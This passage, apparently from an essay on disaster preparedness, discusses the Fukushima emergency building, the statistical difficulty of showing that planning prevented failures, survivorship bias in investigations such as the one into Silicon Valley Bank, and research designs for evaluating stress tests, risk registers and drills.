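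Even at Fukushima, one precaution proved useful. In 2007 an earthquake damaged the offices of another TEPCO nuclear plant and made it hard for staff to reach their emergency room. In response, TEPCO built new emergency buildings at its plants, with foundations that absorb shaking, their own power supply and filtered air. The one at Fukushima Daiichi opened in July 2010, and eight months later staff used it as their base for fighting the meltdowns. There was an earthquake that day, so the building partly served its intended purpose, but it would have been just as useful if the flood had come without one.

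In each case people had prepared something they could use regardless of what caused the emergency, such as a legal power, a quick approval procedure or a safe place to work. Preparations tied to the details of one scenario transferred less well. Hallett found that officials virtually abandoned the 2011 influenza strategy as soon as they faced Covid-19. However, three favourable examples do not show how often plans transfer, and people are more likely to remember the preparations that turned out to be useful.

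### Why the record is hard to read

Even when planning prevents disasters, the record may show little sign of it. Suppose a new rule strengthens 100 dams, halving each one's annual chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years, we should expect one failure instead of two. The chance of seeing at most one failure is about 74 percent with the rule and 41 percent without it. A record of one failure or none would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule had worked.

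Investigators who search the files of a failed institution will also nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. They seldom search the files of institutions that survived, which may contain just as many. The Federal Reserve did make one such comparison, and found that Silicon Valley Bank's 31 unresolved findings were about three times the number at similar banks. That difference makes the warnings more meaningful, but the other banks had about ten each and did not fail. A similar comparison for Fukushima would require knowing how many alarming calculations Japanese engineers had made for other plants, and how many of those were not followed by a disaster.

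The effect of a stress test is also hard to separate from everything else that happens at the same time. In 2009 the American government had already guaranteed much of the banks' new debt, and the Federal Reserve was buying large amounts of bonds to lower interest rates. None of the American banks in the 2022 stress test failed in the spring of 2023. They may have been safer because of the test, because they also faced stricter liquidity rules, or because depositors assumed the government would rescue the largest of them. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its review that causes are very hard to separate when there is only one event to study.

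Rerunning an old test, as Frame and colleagues did, is one of the best ways to tell whether the scenario was too mild or the model was faulty. Investigators can give the original model the events that happened. The scenario was the problem if the model then predicts the losses correctly, and otherwise the model was also wrong. The method can show what officials would have seen, but not whether they would have acted on it. Regulators could make reruns easier by keeping a working copy of every test and its data.

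Researchers could estimate the effect of testing itself by comparing banks just above and just below the size at which the test applies. The United States raised that threshold after 2018, so they could also compare the same banks before and after the change. But some banks deliberately stay below the threshold, so researchers would have to check whether banks cluster just under it. Other rules also change at the same threshold, so they would have to find places where only the test changes. To separate the effect of the test from that of public guarantees, they would need cases in which officials published results without promising to rescue anyone, but used a scenario and gave investors a level of detail similar to those in tests backed by guarantees.

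Old risk registers can be used to count successes as well as failures. The British government has published one since 2008. A researcher could list every serious emergency in the country since then, including those handled well, and check whether the last edition before each one had included it and how severe the scenario was. The researcher could also count the listed dangers that never occurred. This would give a rough rate of omissions instead of a collection of famous ones, though it would be most informative about fairly common emergencies such as floods and power cuts.

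Researchers can more easily test whether planning for one disaster helps with another, because they don't have to wait for a real one. A government could randomly assign hospitals or towns to rehearse for an influenza pandemic, rehearse for a flood, or not rehearse. A year later, it could run an unannounced drill for a different disaster, such as a chemical leak, and measure how quickly each group set up a command centre, found extra staff and warned the public.
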